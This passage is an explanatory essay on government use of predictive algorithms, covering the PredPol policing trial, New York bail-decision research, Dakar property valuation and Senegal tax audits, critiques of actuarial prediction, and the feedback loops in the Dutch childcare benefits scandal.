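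The division-wide result is limited evidence because the boxes accounted for only about 3 per cent of arrests on analyst days and 6 per cent on algorithm days. Even a marked change inside them would barely affect the totals. Across the three divisions combined, Black people made up 49 per cent of those arrested in the boxes on analyst days and 56 per cent on algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues compared ethnic groups within each division and found no statistically significant difference between the maps (p = 0.40), but with only 169 arrests in the analysts' boxes and 326 in the algorithm's, their test could easily have missed a modest difference.

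The trial also could not have detected a slow feedback loop. A draw decided each day whether police used the algorithm's map or the analysts', but arrests and crime reports from all days went into the same police records. If patrols were gradually distorting those records, the distortion would have affected both the algorithm and the analysts, so comparing the days would not have revealed it.

The trial also used existing policing as its baseline. If officers in Southwest were already arresting too many Black residents, they could have kept doing so under both maps without the trial showing a difference. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and only about 1.6 per cent of the department's contacts with the public are arrests. They think it unlikely that such stops rose while arrests did not.

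The published version discloses that two of the three authors, Brantingham and Mohler, co-founded PredPol and were among its directors. The random draw protects the comparison from some kinds of favouritism, but the authors still chose what to measure. The trial supports the limited claim that replacing analysts' maps with PredPol's for a few months did not greatly change the ethnic mix of people arrested across a division.

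### New York's bail judges

A police force can alternate between maps to see which works better, but a court can't both release and jail the same defendant to compare the results. Researchers must usually rely on past decisions, which brings back the problem of selective labels, since nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned for trial. In the commentary *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) calls this the core problem in such comparisons.

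The problem can make an algorithm look better than it is. Suppose two young men have the same charge and the same record, but only one has a family who promise to bring him back to court. The judge releases him and jails the other. An algorithm trained only on released defendants may rate young men with this record as safe to release, because its data don't include the family's promise.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, reduced this problem by using differences in leniency between judges. They studied records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Their algorithm used decision trees to estimate risk from a defendant's age, current charges and criminal history, but not race. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the main label was a missed court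 date. The study often uses "crime" as shorthand for this outcome.

An example with invented numbers shows how the leniency method works:

1. Two judges each see 100 defendants. Chance decides who goes before which judge, so the two groups are alike.
2. The lenient judge releases 90 people and the strict judge releases 80. The court records show whether each released person came back.
3. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk. The researchers treat the 10 riskiest as if they had gone to jail, which leaves 80 people free, the same number as the strict judge released.
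4. The researchers count the missed court dates in both groups of 80. If there are 8 in the algorithm's group and 12 in the strict judge's, the algorithm chose the extra 10 people to jail better than the strict judge did.

Everyone the algorithm ranks was in fact free, so there is no need to guess what a jailed person would have done. In the real data, the stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the next-riskiest defendants. If they had followed the algorithm's ranking, the additional jailing could have prevented about three-quarters more crime than it did, or they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing roughly half as many additional people.

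The judges' errors were largest among the defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest. Judges released almost half of the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released then missed court.

The study's best-known figures come from a broader simulation in which the algorithm makes every decision in the city. Crime would fall by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or the number jailed would fall by up to 41.9 per cent with the same amount of crime. The simulation also showed reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime.

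Kleinberg and colleagues found that a city could have most of these gains and also reduce racial disparity. When the algorithm ranked defendants by risk alone, without race as an input, Black people made up a slightly larger share of those jailed than they did under the judges. The researchers then adjusted the ranking so that the jailed population had the same racial mix as defendants in general, and crime still fell by about 23 per cent. An agency would have to choose to make such an adjustment, and would need to know defendants' race to do it.

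These gains are simulated, since no New York court handed its decisions to the algorithm. Estimating them also requires stronger assumptions than the leniency method does. To jail 41.9 per cent fewer people, the algorithm must release many whom judges jailed, including some whom even lenient judges would have jailed. The researchers had no outcomes for these people, so they assumed they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. That assumption is too optimistic if judges noticed real warning signs that were missing from the files. When the researchers instead assumed that jailed defendants were riskier than released defendants with similar records, the gains shrank but did not disappear.

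The leniency method assumes that cases reach judges more or less at random. Otherwise, lenient judges may have had easier defendants. It also assumes that lenient judges are about as good as the others at using what they see in court, because the algorithm starts with the people the lenient judges released and so benefits from any skill they showed in jailing the first 10. The method only tests how to jail more people than the lenient judges did, so it provides little evidence about releasing more.

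A judge may also care about something that the label does not measure. For example, a judge might jail a man to protect his former partner, even though he is likely to appear in court. A comparison based only on court attendance would count that decision as a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues still found gains when they checked several other outcomes, including new arrests and violent crime, but they could only check outcomes that were in the records. Any real gain would also depend on judges following the algorithm, and in practice they often override such scores.

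Even so, the study's choice of label weakens part of the critics' case. Courts record a defendant's failure to appear no matter where police patrol, so uneven enforcement affects this label much less than it affects drug arrests. It can still affect the criminal histories used as inputs.

The algorithm in the study was also a research model, and the tools courts use may be worse. COMPAS, a commercial risk score, draws on more than 130 undisclosed variables, and American courts have consulted it for more than a million defendants. According to *Psychological AI*, by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. The results of the New York simulation alone don't show that COMPAS improves on human decisions.

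### Property values and tax audits in Senegal

Selective labels are less of a problem if researchers can measure the right answer for cases that no official selected. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, did this during a property tax census in Dakar, Senegal. The tax is a percentage of the rent a property could earn, but the city has almost no reliable records of rents, so officials normally visit a building and use their judgement to estimate its rent.

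The researchers randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, with over 41,600 properties, into two groups. Officials set property values as usual in the first group, while in the second an algorithm calculated them from satellite images and from building features that officials recorded on a tablet. The researchers also tested an algorithm in the second group that used only location and built area, with no input from officials. They judged all three methods against valuations of 2,289 properties by nationally certified assessors, who are better trained and better paid than the field officials.

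The first algorithm reduced the average gap between the recorded and the assessed value by 45 per cent compared with the officials. A simpler version without the officials' input did better, reducing it by 56 per cent, because officials had entered some of the building features wrongly.

Officials also tended to undervalue expensive properties, so these were taxed at a lower effective rate than cheap ones. Under the officials' valuations, the effective tax rate was 1.7 per cent for the most valuable fifth of properties and 3.8 per cent for the least valuable fifth. The tax code implied rates of 8.6 and 4.4 per cent respectively. The first algorithm raised the rate for the top fifth to 5.2 per cent and the second to 6.6 per cent, both still below the tax code's rate but much closer to it.

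Corruption could have explained the low valuations, so Knebelmann and colleagues showed officials photographs of properties and asked for their estimates. The officials had nothing to gain from a low answer but still undervalued the expensive buildings, which suggests that they lacked knowledge. The exercise also revealed a bias, because officials valued the same property 31 per cent lower when the description said its owner was retired, although retired people in the area did not own cheaper properties or have lower incomes.

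Officials did better than the algorithm on the cheapest fifth of properties. They were less likely to set a value too high, and they seemed to make good use of what they learned from owners and tenants. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that a government worried about overcharging these owners should have officials value their properties and use the algorithm for the rest.

The researchers calibrated the algorithms on 4,916 valuations by the same kind of assessor who supplied the benchmark, which could have favoured the algorithms. They tested the algorithms on properties left out of the calibration, and then recalibrated them with values from their own surveys. The recalibrated versions were less accurate but still predicted better than the officials. However, only one assessor valued each property, so the study can't measure any bias the assessors had.

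In another experiment in Senegal, an algorithm did worse than tax inspectors at choosing audits. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, had inspectors choose half of the country's annual audits and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm choose the other half. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits than their own. The algorithm's audits also detected 47 per cent less evasion than the inspectors' choices, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

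Knebelmann and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. First, the audit inspectors were highly skilled, whereas the field officials in Dakar knew little about expensive property. Second, the designers of the audit algorithm had no measure of true tax evasion to calibrate it against, so they used a formula based on international practice. The property algorithms, by contrast, learned from thousands of independent valuations.

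Fraud models are often closer to the audit case. An agency knows about fraud mainly from the cases it chose to investigate, and some of its investigators may be very good at choosing them. Evidence that an algorithm beats officials at valuing buildings is therefore little help in judging whether another algorithm will beat them at finding fraud, unless the agency has outcomes from cases that neither the investigators nor the algorithm picked.

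### Why an algorithm may be easier to inspect

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that human decisions are more opaque than algorithmic ones when someone has to prove discrimination. This is nearly the opposite of Lum and Isaac's argument that handing decisions to a computer weakens accountability.

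An official who turns down a claim can give a respectable reason that was not the real one, and may even believe it, because people are often unaware of their own biases. A lawyer can ask what would have happened if the claimant had been Dutch, but the official can only guess. Statistics on the official's past decisions may help, although two claimants rarely differ only in nationality, and the official may have seen information that was never recorded in the file.

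An algorithm's designers have to be more specific, and Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) argue in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* that this makes bias easier to probe. The designers must choose the outcome to predict, the inputs and the cases the program learns from, and an investigator can question each choice. The investigator can also change one detail of a case and run the model again, as Lighthouse Reports did with language skills in Rotterdam.

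The program that scores people may consist of 500 decision trees that nobody can follow by reading. A separate program built it from a particular set of data to predict a stated target, and bias often enters through the choice of data or target. If an agency trains a model to predict arrests when it wants to know about crime, an investigator can find that mistake by checking the target, without understanding the trees.

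Human judgement can also be tested, but with more limits than an algorithm. In Dakar, researchers changed the description of a property's owner and kept the photograph the same to see whether officials valued the property differently. The test needed the officials' cooperation and used made-up cases. It measured a tendency across a group of officials, so it could not establish why one official had undervalued a particular house. If a model has been stored, an investigator can rerun the actual decision as often as necessary.

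For any of this to work, the investigator needs three things:

- The training data, including the details of how cases entered them, which Rotterdam declined to give.
- The objective, meaning the exact label that the program learned to predict and the reason for choosing it.
- The code, or at least a working copy of the model that the investigator can run on altered cases, along with a record of which version the agency used and when.

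Kleinberg and his co-authors accept that these benefits do not come automatically, and that the way people now use algorithms can increase the risk of discrimination. Outsiders also rarely get access to the algorithms. Rotterdam was the only city that gave Lighthouse Reports its fraud model, and the makers of COMPAS keep its variables secret. A defendant challenging a COMPAS score can cross-examine the official who relied on it, but that official can't see how it was calculated either.

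Some of this secrecy is avoidable, because a useful model can be simple. *Psychological AI* describes a method for predicting failure to appear in court, called select-regress-and-round, that uses machine learning to choose the inputs and then deliberately gives up some precision by rounding. Dakar's most accurate algorithm used two inputs, location and built area. A defence lawyer or a property owner could check a rule this simple if the agency published it.

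## The view that officials should not act on such predictions at all

Some critics would object to a risk score even if it were accurate, simple and open to inspection. Suppose a court's model is perfectly calibrated. Of every 100 defendants whom it gives a 30 per cent risk of missing trial, 70 would return if released, and nobody can tell in advance which 70. A judge who jails all 100 locks up 70 people because of what the other 30 would do, and locks up those 30 before they have done it.

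The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt made the fullest version of this case in *Against Prediction* (2007). He opposed what he called actuarial methods, which judge people by statistical links between group traits and group offending. *Against Judgment*, Katherine Barnes's 2008 review of the book, recounts that early parole boards sorted prisoners into types such as "Farm boy" and "Mean citizen", and that in the 1970s California adopted a parole formula with race as one of its four factors. But Harcourt's argument also applies to better methods. He thought courts had come to use a criminal record mainly to predict future crime, and had neglected what punishment a person deserves for a past crime.

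Barnes replies that judges can use a forecast and still consider what it leaves out, and that overusing predictions is a failure of human judgement. This is fair, but it doesn't help a defendant whose judge does overuse them. The objection about what people deserve is also stronger against jail than against inspections, which officials can justify by suspicion alone. Harcourt's other two arguments are about the effects of targeting, and they apply to inspections as well.

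### The ratchet

Harcourt used the term "ratchet effect" for a growing gap between a group's share of offenders and its share of the people punished. An example with invented numbers shows how a correct prediction can cause this effect.

A town has 10,000 drivers, 2,000 of them from a minority. Ten per cent of minority drivers and 7.5 per cent of the rest have drugs in their cars, so 200 of the 800 offenders, or 25 per cent, are from the minority. Police search 1,000 drivers a year. In the first year they choose drivers at random. After that, they divide their searches between the two groups in proportion to the number of offenders they found in each the year before.

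| Year | Minority share of searches | Minority share of people caught | Minority share of offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% | 25% |
| 3 | 31% | 37% | 25% |
| 4 | 37% | 44% | 25% |
| 5 | 44% | 51% | 25% |

Officers record every search honestly, and minority drivers are somewhat more likely to carry drugs. Even so, by the fifth year minority drivers make up half of the people caught. The urn model behaves similarly when two areas have different crime rates. Harcourt adds that heavier punishment makes it harder for members of the group to find work and get an education, which can lead to more offending.

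Barnes points out that the yearly growth depends on the police mistakenly treating the people they caught as a fair sample of offenders, although they searched one group more heavily. If they compared how often searches of each group found drugs, they would get 10 and 7.5 per cent every year and have no new reason to shift their searches. The example also assumes that drivers ignore the searches. If minority drivers responded by carrying drugs less often, searches of them would find less, and sensible police would move some searches to other drivers. Harcourt later accepted that the ratchet does not fit a model in which everyone acts rationally.

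But correcting the mistake does not remove the disproportion. If drivers don't change their behaviour in response to searches, police who know the true offending rates and want as many finds as possible will search only minority drivers, who will then make up 100 per cent of the people caught. The part of Harcourt's argument that still holds is that if police search a group more heavily than its numbers warrant, and its offending does not fall enough to compensate, its share of the people punished will exceed its share of offenders.

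### How targeting can increase crime

Some economists defend profiling because offenders respond to it. In a model by John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd, police search whichever group is more often found with drugs, its members respond by carrying drugs less often, and this continues until searches of each group are equally successful. Harcourt objected that policing should reduce crime, not make searches successful. When police move checks to one group, people in the other group are less likely to be caught, and some may offend more.

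Suppose each check on the majority deters 0.3 offences and each check on the minority deters 0.1. If police move 100 checks from the majority to the minority, the majority commits 30 more offences (100 × 0.3) and the minority 10 fewer (100 × 0.1), a net increase of 20. At the offending rates in the earlier example, those 100 checks would catch about 10 people instead of 7 or 8, so the force's success rate would improve even though crime went up.

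The statistician Cosma Shalizi suggests in *Harcourt contra divinationem*, his review of the book, that the minority might respond less because its members have fewer legal ways to earn money. The size of the groups matters too. Harcourt's argument uses elasticity, the percentage by which offending falls when enforcement rises by 1 per cent. Suppose both groups have an elasticity of 0.05 and receive 1,000 checks each, while the majority commits 6,000 offences and the minority 2,000. Another 100 checks on either group would be a 10 per cent increase and would cut its offending by 0.5 per cent, which is 30 offences in the majority but 10 in the minority. Moving checks from the majority to the minority could therefore increase total offending even if both groups were equally responsive in percentage terms.

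If the two deterrence figures were swapped, the same move would prevent 20 offences. It is not known which case is typical. The criminologist Peter Moskos found the argument intriguing "but more as theory than as practice", and Harcourt himself acknowledged that American data on police searches lacked the necessary measurements. His opponents lack them too. *Racial Profiling*, a philosophical article on the practice, assumes that searching some racial groups more heavily eliminates more crime than other measures that are equally disruptive and expensive.

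To find out whether targeting reduces crime in a particular place, researchers would need to know three things:

- How often members of each group offend when police choose whom to check at random. Harcourt called this the natural offending rate. The success rate of ordinary searches is usually much higher, because officers pick people who look suspicious.
- How much each group's offending changes when checks on it increase or decrease. Police would have to vary the number of checks deliberately, and researchers would have to count offences by some method that does not depend on those checks.
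- Whether offenders switch to something else. After airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell dramatically, but bombings, assassinations and hostage-taking rose by proportionally more, according to Harcourt (2006) in *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11*.

In a benefits office, the result would also depend on how many breaches are deliberate. The risk of an inspection won't deter a claimant who has misread a form. An agency that targets people who often make such mistakes may recover some money without preventing much fraud.

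### Limited staff and random checks

An agency that gives up prediction must still decide which cases to look at. Amsterdam still had applications to check after it abandoned its pilot. Harcourt proposed choosing people at random. He did not want officials to go back to intuition, and Shalizi, summarising Harcourt's view, notes that the public can scrutinise intuition even less than a formula.

Random selection also burdens innocent people, and often more of them. Suppose that 5 per cent of claims are wrong and an office wants to find 100 of them. It would have to check about 2,000 claims at random, of which 1,900 would be correct. With a model whose flags are right 25 per cent of the time, it would need only 400 checks, 300 of them on innocent claimants. This is a strong reply to Harcourt when a model is much better than chance, but a weak one when the model's flags are right only 6 per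 cent of the time, because the office would still check almost 1,600 innocent people.

Random checks also spread the 1,900 visits over all claimants, whereas inspectors using the model may visit the same sort of household every year. I doubt many people would prefer 1,900 home searches to 300, but if a check is only a letter asking for a bank statement, spreading the checks widely may be worth doing more of them.

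Deciding who goes to jail by chance is harder to defend. Harcourt (2010) argued in *Risk as a Proxy for Race* that governments should send fewer people to prison, instead of using predictions to release some early. That might shrink the problem considerably, but judges would still have to decide what to do with the remaining defendants.

### Seven flaws, and which of them accuracy would cure

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make a broader case in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They use "predictive optimization" to mean using machine learning to predict a future outcome for a person and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. COMPAS fits the definition. PredPol does not, because it ranks places, and a fraud model such as Rotterdam's fits only loosely, because it estimates whether someone has already broken a rule.

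They identified seven recurring flaws. The last column of the table shows what would happen to each flaw if a model predicted its label well for the people an agency actually scores.

| Flaw | Example | If the model is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A higher bail amount, set because of a high risk score, can make reoffending more likely | Remains |
| The label differs from what the agency cares about | A child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicts foster placements and repeat referrals, not maltreatment | Remains |
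| The training data differ from the cases scored | In some places that used one pretrial tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data | Disappears |
| People's futures are hard to predict | A formula with two inputs nearly matched COMPAS, which had 137 | Disappears |
| Errors fall unevenly on different groups | If groups offend at different rates, a calibrated model cannot give them equal false positive rates | Remains unless the model is perfect |
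| People cannot effectively contest a decision | Defendants cannot correct wrong criminal-history data used by COMPAS | Remains |
| People adapt their behaviour to the model | COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal" | Can reappear once people learn what counts |

When a model is accurate, the most important of these objections is that officials can predict an outcome without knowing what to do about it. A court may know who is likely to miss a hearing but not what would get them there, and for some defendants a reminder is enough. In Allegheny County, a child may get a high score because of abuse or because the family is poor. Material help could solve the second problem, but the score does not distinguish between them.

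Kleinberg and colleagues have argued that many policy decisions need only a prediction, much as someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real policy problem of this kind. Their reply is strong for bail, since jail or a high bail amount can change what a defendant does later. It is weaker for tax and benefit inspections, because checking last year's claim cannot change whether it was correct. An inspector may still need to know which checks will recover money or prevent hardship, but a prediction comes closer to being enough than it does for bail.

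"Against Predictive Optimization" examines eight systems, chosen from 47 for their wide use and serious consequences. It reports at least partial evidence of every flaw it describes in every system. Much of the evidence is circumstantial, often because the developers publish so little, and a sample chosen this way cannot show how common the flaws are elsewhere. Several of the flaws also affect human decisions. For example, a judge working without a risk score doesn't know what would get a defendant to return to court either.

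Wang and colleagues want officials to treat such systems as illegitimate until the developer or agency justifies their use, and they supply 27 questions for it to answer. They do not conclude that governments should ban all such systems, and they accept that a flawed one may be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, would cause serious harm. An agency could therefore still make the argument from limited staff, but it would have to show that it had considered other methods.

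One alternative to prediction is a published rule. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities gave priority by categories such as age and occupation. People could understand these rules, argue about them and plan around them. The authorities could consider who was likely to die and also reward health workers for the risks they had taken. But rules are often crude, and well-organised groups can lobby to be included. Wang and colleagues also suggest lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard, for example for college places or research grants, but they doubt that lotteries suit bail.

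### The presumption of fraud

In benefits administration, the law professor Michele Gilman (2026) objects less to the prediction than to what agencies infer from it. She argues in *Code and Consequences* that American agencies start from a "fraud-first presumption", so they treat overpayments as dishonesty and leave claimants to prove otherwise. Before the pandemic, she writes, most supposed fraud was either honest mistakes or theft by others in the system, such as caseworkers. A study of food-stamp hearings in Colorado found that judges accepted very weak evidence of intent, such as a claimant's signature on a complex sixteen-page form.

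A model that accurately predicts overpayments can still give officials no grounds to accuse someone of fraud, because fraud requires intent. The labels used in Rotterdam also did not take intent into account.

Accuracy also helps little when fraud is very rare. In 2025 the US Social Security Administration ran automated checks on benefit claims made by phone and found that only 2 of 110,000 had a high probability of being fraudulent. A model that caught both but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others would flag about 1,100 honest people, so more than 99 per cent of its flags would be wrong. The agency's checks may have missed some fraud, but the true number of fraudulent claims would have to be hundreds of times higher for most flags to be right.

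Fraud is not always rare. Gilman cites an official estimate that thieves took between $100 billion and $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11 to 15 per cent of the total paid. She attributes most of today's real fraud to organised criminals who use stolen identities and file claims with bots. An agency needs some way to find these criminals, and presuming that claimants are honest is not enough.

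Gilman would therefore keep algorithmic flags but change how officials may respond to them. A flag would indicate a "possible overpayment", and officials would avoid the word "fraud" at least until a human adjudicator had found intent on the balance of the evidence. Agencies would simplify their forms, test models before using them on claimants, and look for underpayments as seriously as overpayments. A former caseworker she quotes says staff can be penalised for approving too much but face no consequences for denying people money they are owed.

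### Predictions that direct help

The same score can have very different consequences depending on how officials use it. If a court uses a high risk of a missed hearing to decide who gets a reminder, a mistake results in one unnecessary message, but detaining someone by mistake can keep them in jail for weeks. Wang and colleagues accept a version of this reply, and demand more justification for systems that impose burdens than for those that hand out opportunities.

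Help can still go to the wrong people. A university may offer support to a student who is likely to drop out, then learn that she is moving to another city. The label can also be wrong in a way that favours the better-off. ImpactPro, a commercial tool for choosing patients for extra care, used past healthcare costs as a measure of medical need. Wang and colleagues note that people with poor access to care may cost little because they go untreated.

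Where help is scarce, giving someone a low score for need also means refusing them help. Peru uses a system called SISFOH to classify households by poverty and determine who is eligible for social support. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* covers a study by Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi, who argue that such systems influence how a government defines poverty and whom it considers deserving. They do not oppose governments using AI for this purpose, but they want people to be able to challenge the classifications and get them revised.

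## Do the loops occur in deployed systems?

Most evidence for feedback loops comes from simulations, where a researcher sets the true amount of crime and can measure how far a forecast is from it. A working agency doesn't know how much crime or fraud there is. Its documents may show that officials used a model to help decide which cases to examine and that their findings went back into the training data. But showing that this made the model less accurate also requires outcomes from cases selected without the model.

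The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the best-documented case, because parliament, a regulator and outside consultants all examined the tax authority's systems afterwards. They found a model that learned from the applications it had selected, and a separate list of suspects whose data went into other risk models. Both designs contained a feedback loop, but their effect on the accuracy of the records is much less certain.

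### A model that learned from its own selections

The Dutch state pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the exact amount after the year ends, so parents who received too much must repay the excess. Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits department, wanted to catch mistakes before it paid. Between April 2013 and November 2019, it used a risk classification model to choose which new applications and changes officials would check by hand. The finance ministry explained the model to parliament in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021).

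Staff drew up a set of indicators in 2013 and trained the model on applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. The indicators that best separated the two groups got the most weight. For example, the distance between a family's home and its childcare would get more weight if long distances were more common among incorrect applications.

Every month the model gave each pending application a risk score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2. Officials checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had staff for. Rent benefit had its own version of the model, and the two versions together sent officials more than 90,000 applications from 2014 to 2019, according to PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023), a study the government commissioned.

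The officials' verdicts then became new training examples, along with verdicts on some applications picked at random. Each retraining changed the weights and dropped indicators that no longer helped. This self-learning element, which later drew much criticism, is what Pagan and colleagues call a model loop.

One of the several dozen indicators recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and a "no" raised the score. Toeslagen included it because a criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names, and because staff said they found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality.

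In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It found in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that Toeslagen did not need to use nationality, because a less intrusive method was available. The legal test is whether a foreign applicant lives in the country lawfully, and the model had no indicator for that. The regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million over privacy violations in the scandal, the trade publication Nextens reported.

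Selection had consequences even for people who had done nothing wrong. New applicants waited a month, and sometimes several, for their first payment, which could put them in financial difficulty. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the immediate effect of selection as a suspension of benefits. The Ministerie van Financiën gives a narrower account, in which people who already received a benefit kept getting the old amount and waited only for the increase they had asked for.

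### Whether the model confirmed its own suspicions

After checking the applications the model had selected, officials reduced the benefit in two-thirds of cases and raised it in 6 per cent. PwC concludes that Toeslagen spared more than 60,000 people a later repayment. On these figures, the model was good at finding mistakes.

But some of the reductions were mistakes. The Ministerie van Financiën acknowledges that officials could cut a correct benefit when an applicant did not send the requested documents or Toeslagen failed to record them properly. Since verdicts became training examples, some of these cases probably trained the model to treat correct applications as incorrect. People who struggle with paperwork would then get higher scores and more requests for documents, and the resulting cuts would appear to be further evidence that the scores were right.

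According to Amnesty International, the tax authority also had to show that its new detection methods brought in enough money to cover their costs, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible whether or not an accusation was correct. It is not known how many labels were wrong for either reason, so the two-thirds figure doesn't show how accurate the model was.

The history of the citizenship indicator suggests the opposite. Its weight shrank over the years, and Toeslagen removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. The Ministerie van Financiën says the weight shrank because the model kept receiving examples of correct applications from people who were not Dutch. If so, retraining weakened a prejudice that people had built in at the start. The example of the invented districts, North and South, suggests why this could happen. A model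 that learns what share of checks find something wrong does not penalise a group merely because officials check it often. The randomly picked applications would also have helped.

There are other possible explanations. Toeslagen was putting more help on its website in those years, partly in other languages, so foreign applicants may have made fewer mistakes. An indicator can also become redundant because others carry the same information. One of the model's strong indicators was how much parents paid towards childcare themselves, since officials more often found mistakes where this contribution was small. The state covered up to 96 per cent of costs for families on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes, so a small contribution mostly reflected a low income. If foreign applicants were poorer on average, the model could keep selecting them without data on their citizenship.

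At the end of 2019 Toeslagen described the 1,000 highest childcare scores to an advisory committee. People without Dutch nationality, single parents, city residents and families with incomes below €20,000 were overrepresented. The Ministerie van Financiën attributes this partly to poorer families receiving the largest benefits, but could not rule out bias. Until then staff had evaluated how the model worked technically, how officials handled the cases and how much money it brought in, but had not looked closely enough at whom it selected.

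A full reconstruction is no longer possible because nobody documented the training before March 2016. Any bias in the original examples would have mattered most in those first three years. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens did obtain eight scorecards, which list the points for each indicator, covering March 2016 to April 2019. On the May 2018 card, the two answers to the citizenship question still differed by nine points. When Toeslagen started work on a replacement in 2020, it decided not to reuse the old examples of correct and incorrect applications.

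### The monitoring list

The tax authority also kept a monitoring list, the *toezichtslijst*, of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. The list was part of the process for handling tip-offs and other fraud signals, not part of the risk classification model. Staff recorded these signals in a register called FSV. An employee at the fraud desk chose by hand which signals to register, according to PwC's *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021).

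Drawing on that study, *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe describes the list as a "runaway" feedback loop. Once someone was on the list, the tax authority's risk models flagged any further signal about them and passed it to a caseworker. Until 2019 the authority also used data from the list to train and test those models. The average stay on the list was 4.8 years.

In an invented example, two families each have a 10 per cent chance of making a small mistake in any year. Officials check the family on the list every year, while the other has a 2 per cent chance of being checked each year. After five years, the listed family has a 41 per cent chance of having a recorded mistake, compared with 1 per cent for the other. As with North and South, a model that counts recorded mistakes per family would wrongly rate listed families as about 40 times as risky, although the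 two are equally careful.

Using the list for testing makes the error harder to notice. If listed families have most of the recorded mistakes, a model that flags listed families will do well in the test.

Enbergs and colleagues show how the loop was built, but they don't measure how many wrong findings it caused or how far the list changed any model's scores. They call this type of design "runaway", but no series of figures shows suspicion accelerating. They also don't say that the risk classification model used the list. The two systems may have been connected in another way, since about 2 per cent of the applications that the classification model selected were followed by an entry in the FSV register. PwC could not tell whether the model's selection had led to those entries.

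There are better figures for the register than for the monitoring list. PwC studied a sample of 450 files to estimate what happened to the 9,084 people whom Toeslagen registered between 2014 and 2019. Officials decided that about 64 per cent had received money they were not entitled to and that 13 per cent had received the right amount. For the other 23 per cent the conclusion is unknown. A finding of overpayment did not mean that the person had cheated. Officials took 117 days on average to deal with a signal, which makes an average stay of nearly five years on the monitoring list hard to justify.

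The register also led officials to treat suspicion as proof, without an algorithm. Staff ticked a box marked "1x1" for 4,108 people to indicate possible fraud, but the debt collection department took the tick to mean proven fraud. It refused about 1,000 of these people a personal payment plan or a debt settlement, so they had to repay within 24 months at most, whatever they could afford. The same thing happened with the Dutch police entries on "mobile banditry", where the record came to look more certain although nobody had learned anything new about the person.

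### How much of the harm came from the models

An estimated 26,000 parents were wrongly treated as deliberate fraudsters between 2012 and 2018, and the Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The wrongful accusations began before Toeslagen, the Dutch benefits office, had its risk classification model, and much of the damage came from rules that applied regardless of how a family had come to officials' attention. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) therefore overstates the algorithm's role when it describes the anti-fraud policy behind the scandal as based on a risk-detection algorithm.

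Under the most damaging rule, a family could lose the whole benefit over a small fault. According to Amnesty International, the tax authority could reclaim everything it had paid if a signature was missing from the childcare contract, or if the parents paid their own contribution late or only in part. A family with €10,000 in childcare costs and an income low enough for the state to cover 96 per cent would receive €9,600 and have to pay the other €400 itself. If it paid only €300, a proportional rule might recognise €9,900 of costs and ask for €96 back, but under the all-or-nothing rule the family would owe €9,600. A rich family that made the same mistake would owe about €3,300, because it had received less.

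A large debt then counted as evidence of bad intent. If officials had labelled parents as fraudsters and the parents owed more than €3,000, the tax authority automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which ruled out repayment in instalments. By making debts larger, the harsh repayment rule helped to produce the evidence that seemed to justify it.

PwC found this mark on about 4 per cent of the applications the model selected, or roughly 3,600. It could not say how many of these marks resulted from the model's selection, because other investigations could also lead to one. The figure also covers rent benefit, so it isn't a share of the 26,000 parents. It suggests that selection by the model was not the main way people got the mark, although having to repay in full could ruin families that never got it.

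Many parents came under suspicion through investigations of whole childcare agencies and their clients. From 2016 to 2019 a screening team wrote 79 preliminary reports on possible organised fraud. It consulted risk scores for 41 of them, but the scores were a factor in the outcome of only three, which concerned 139 people. Staff also searched by nationality without using the model. Amnesty International reports that in one case they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality because of suspicions about 120 to 150 Ghanaians. Bouwmeester writes that the model targeted people with a second nationality, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that it treated anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch.

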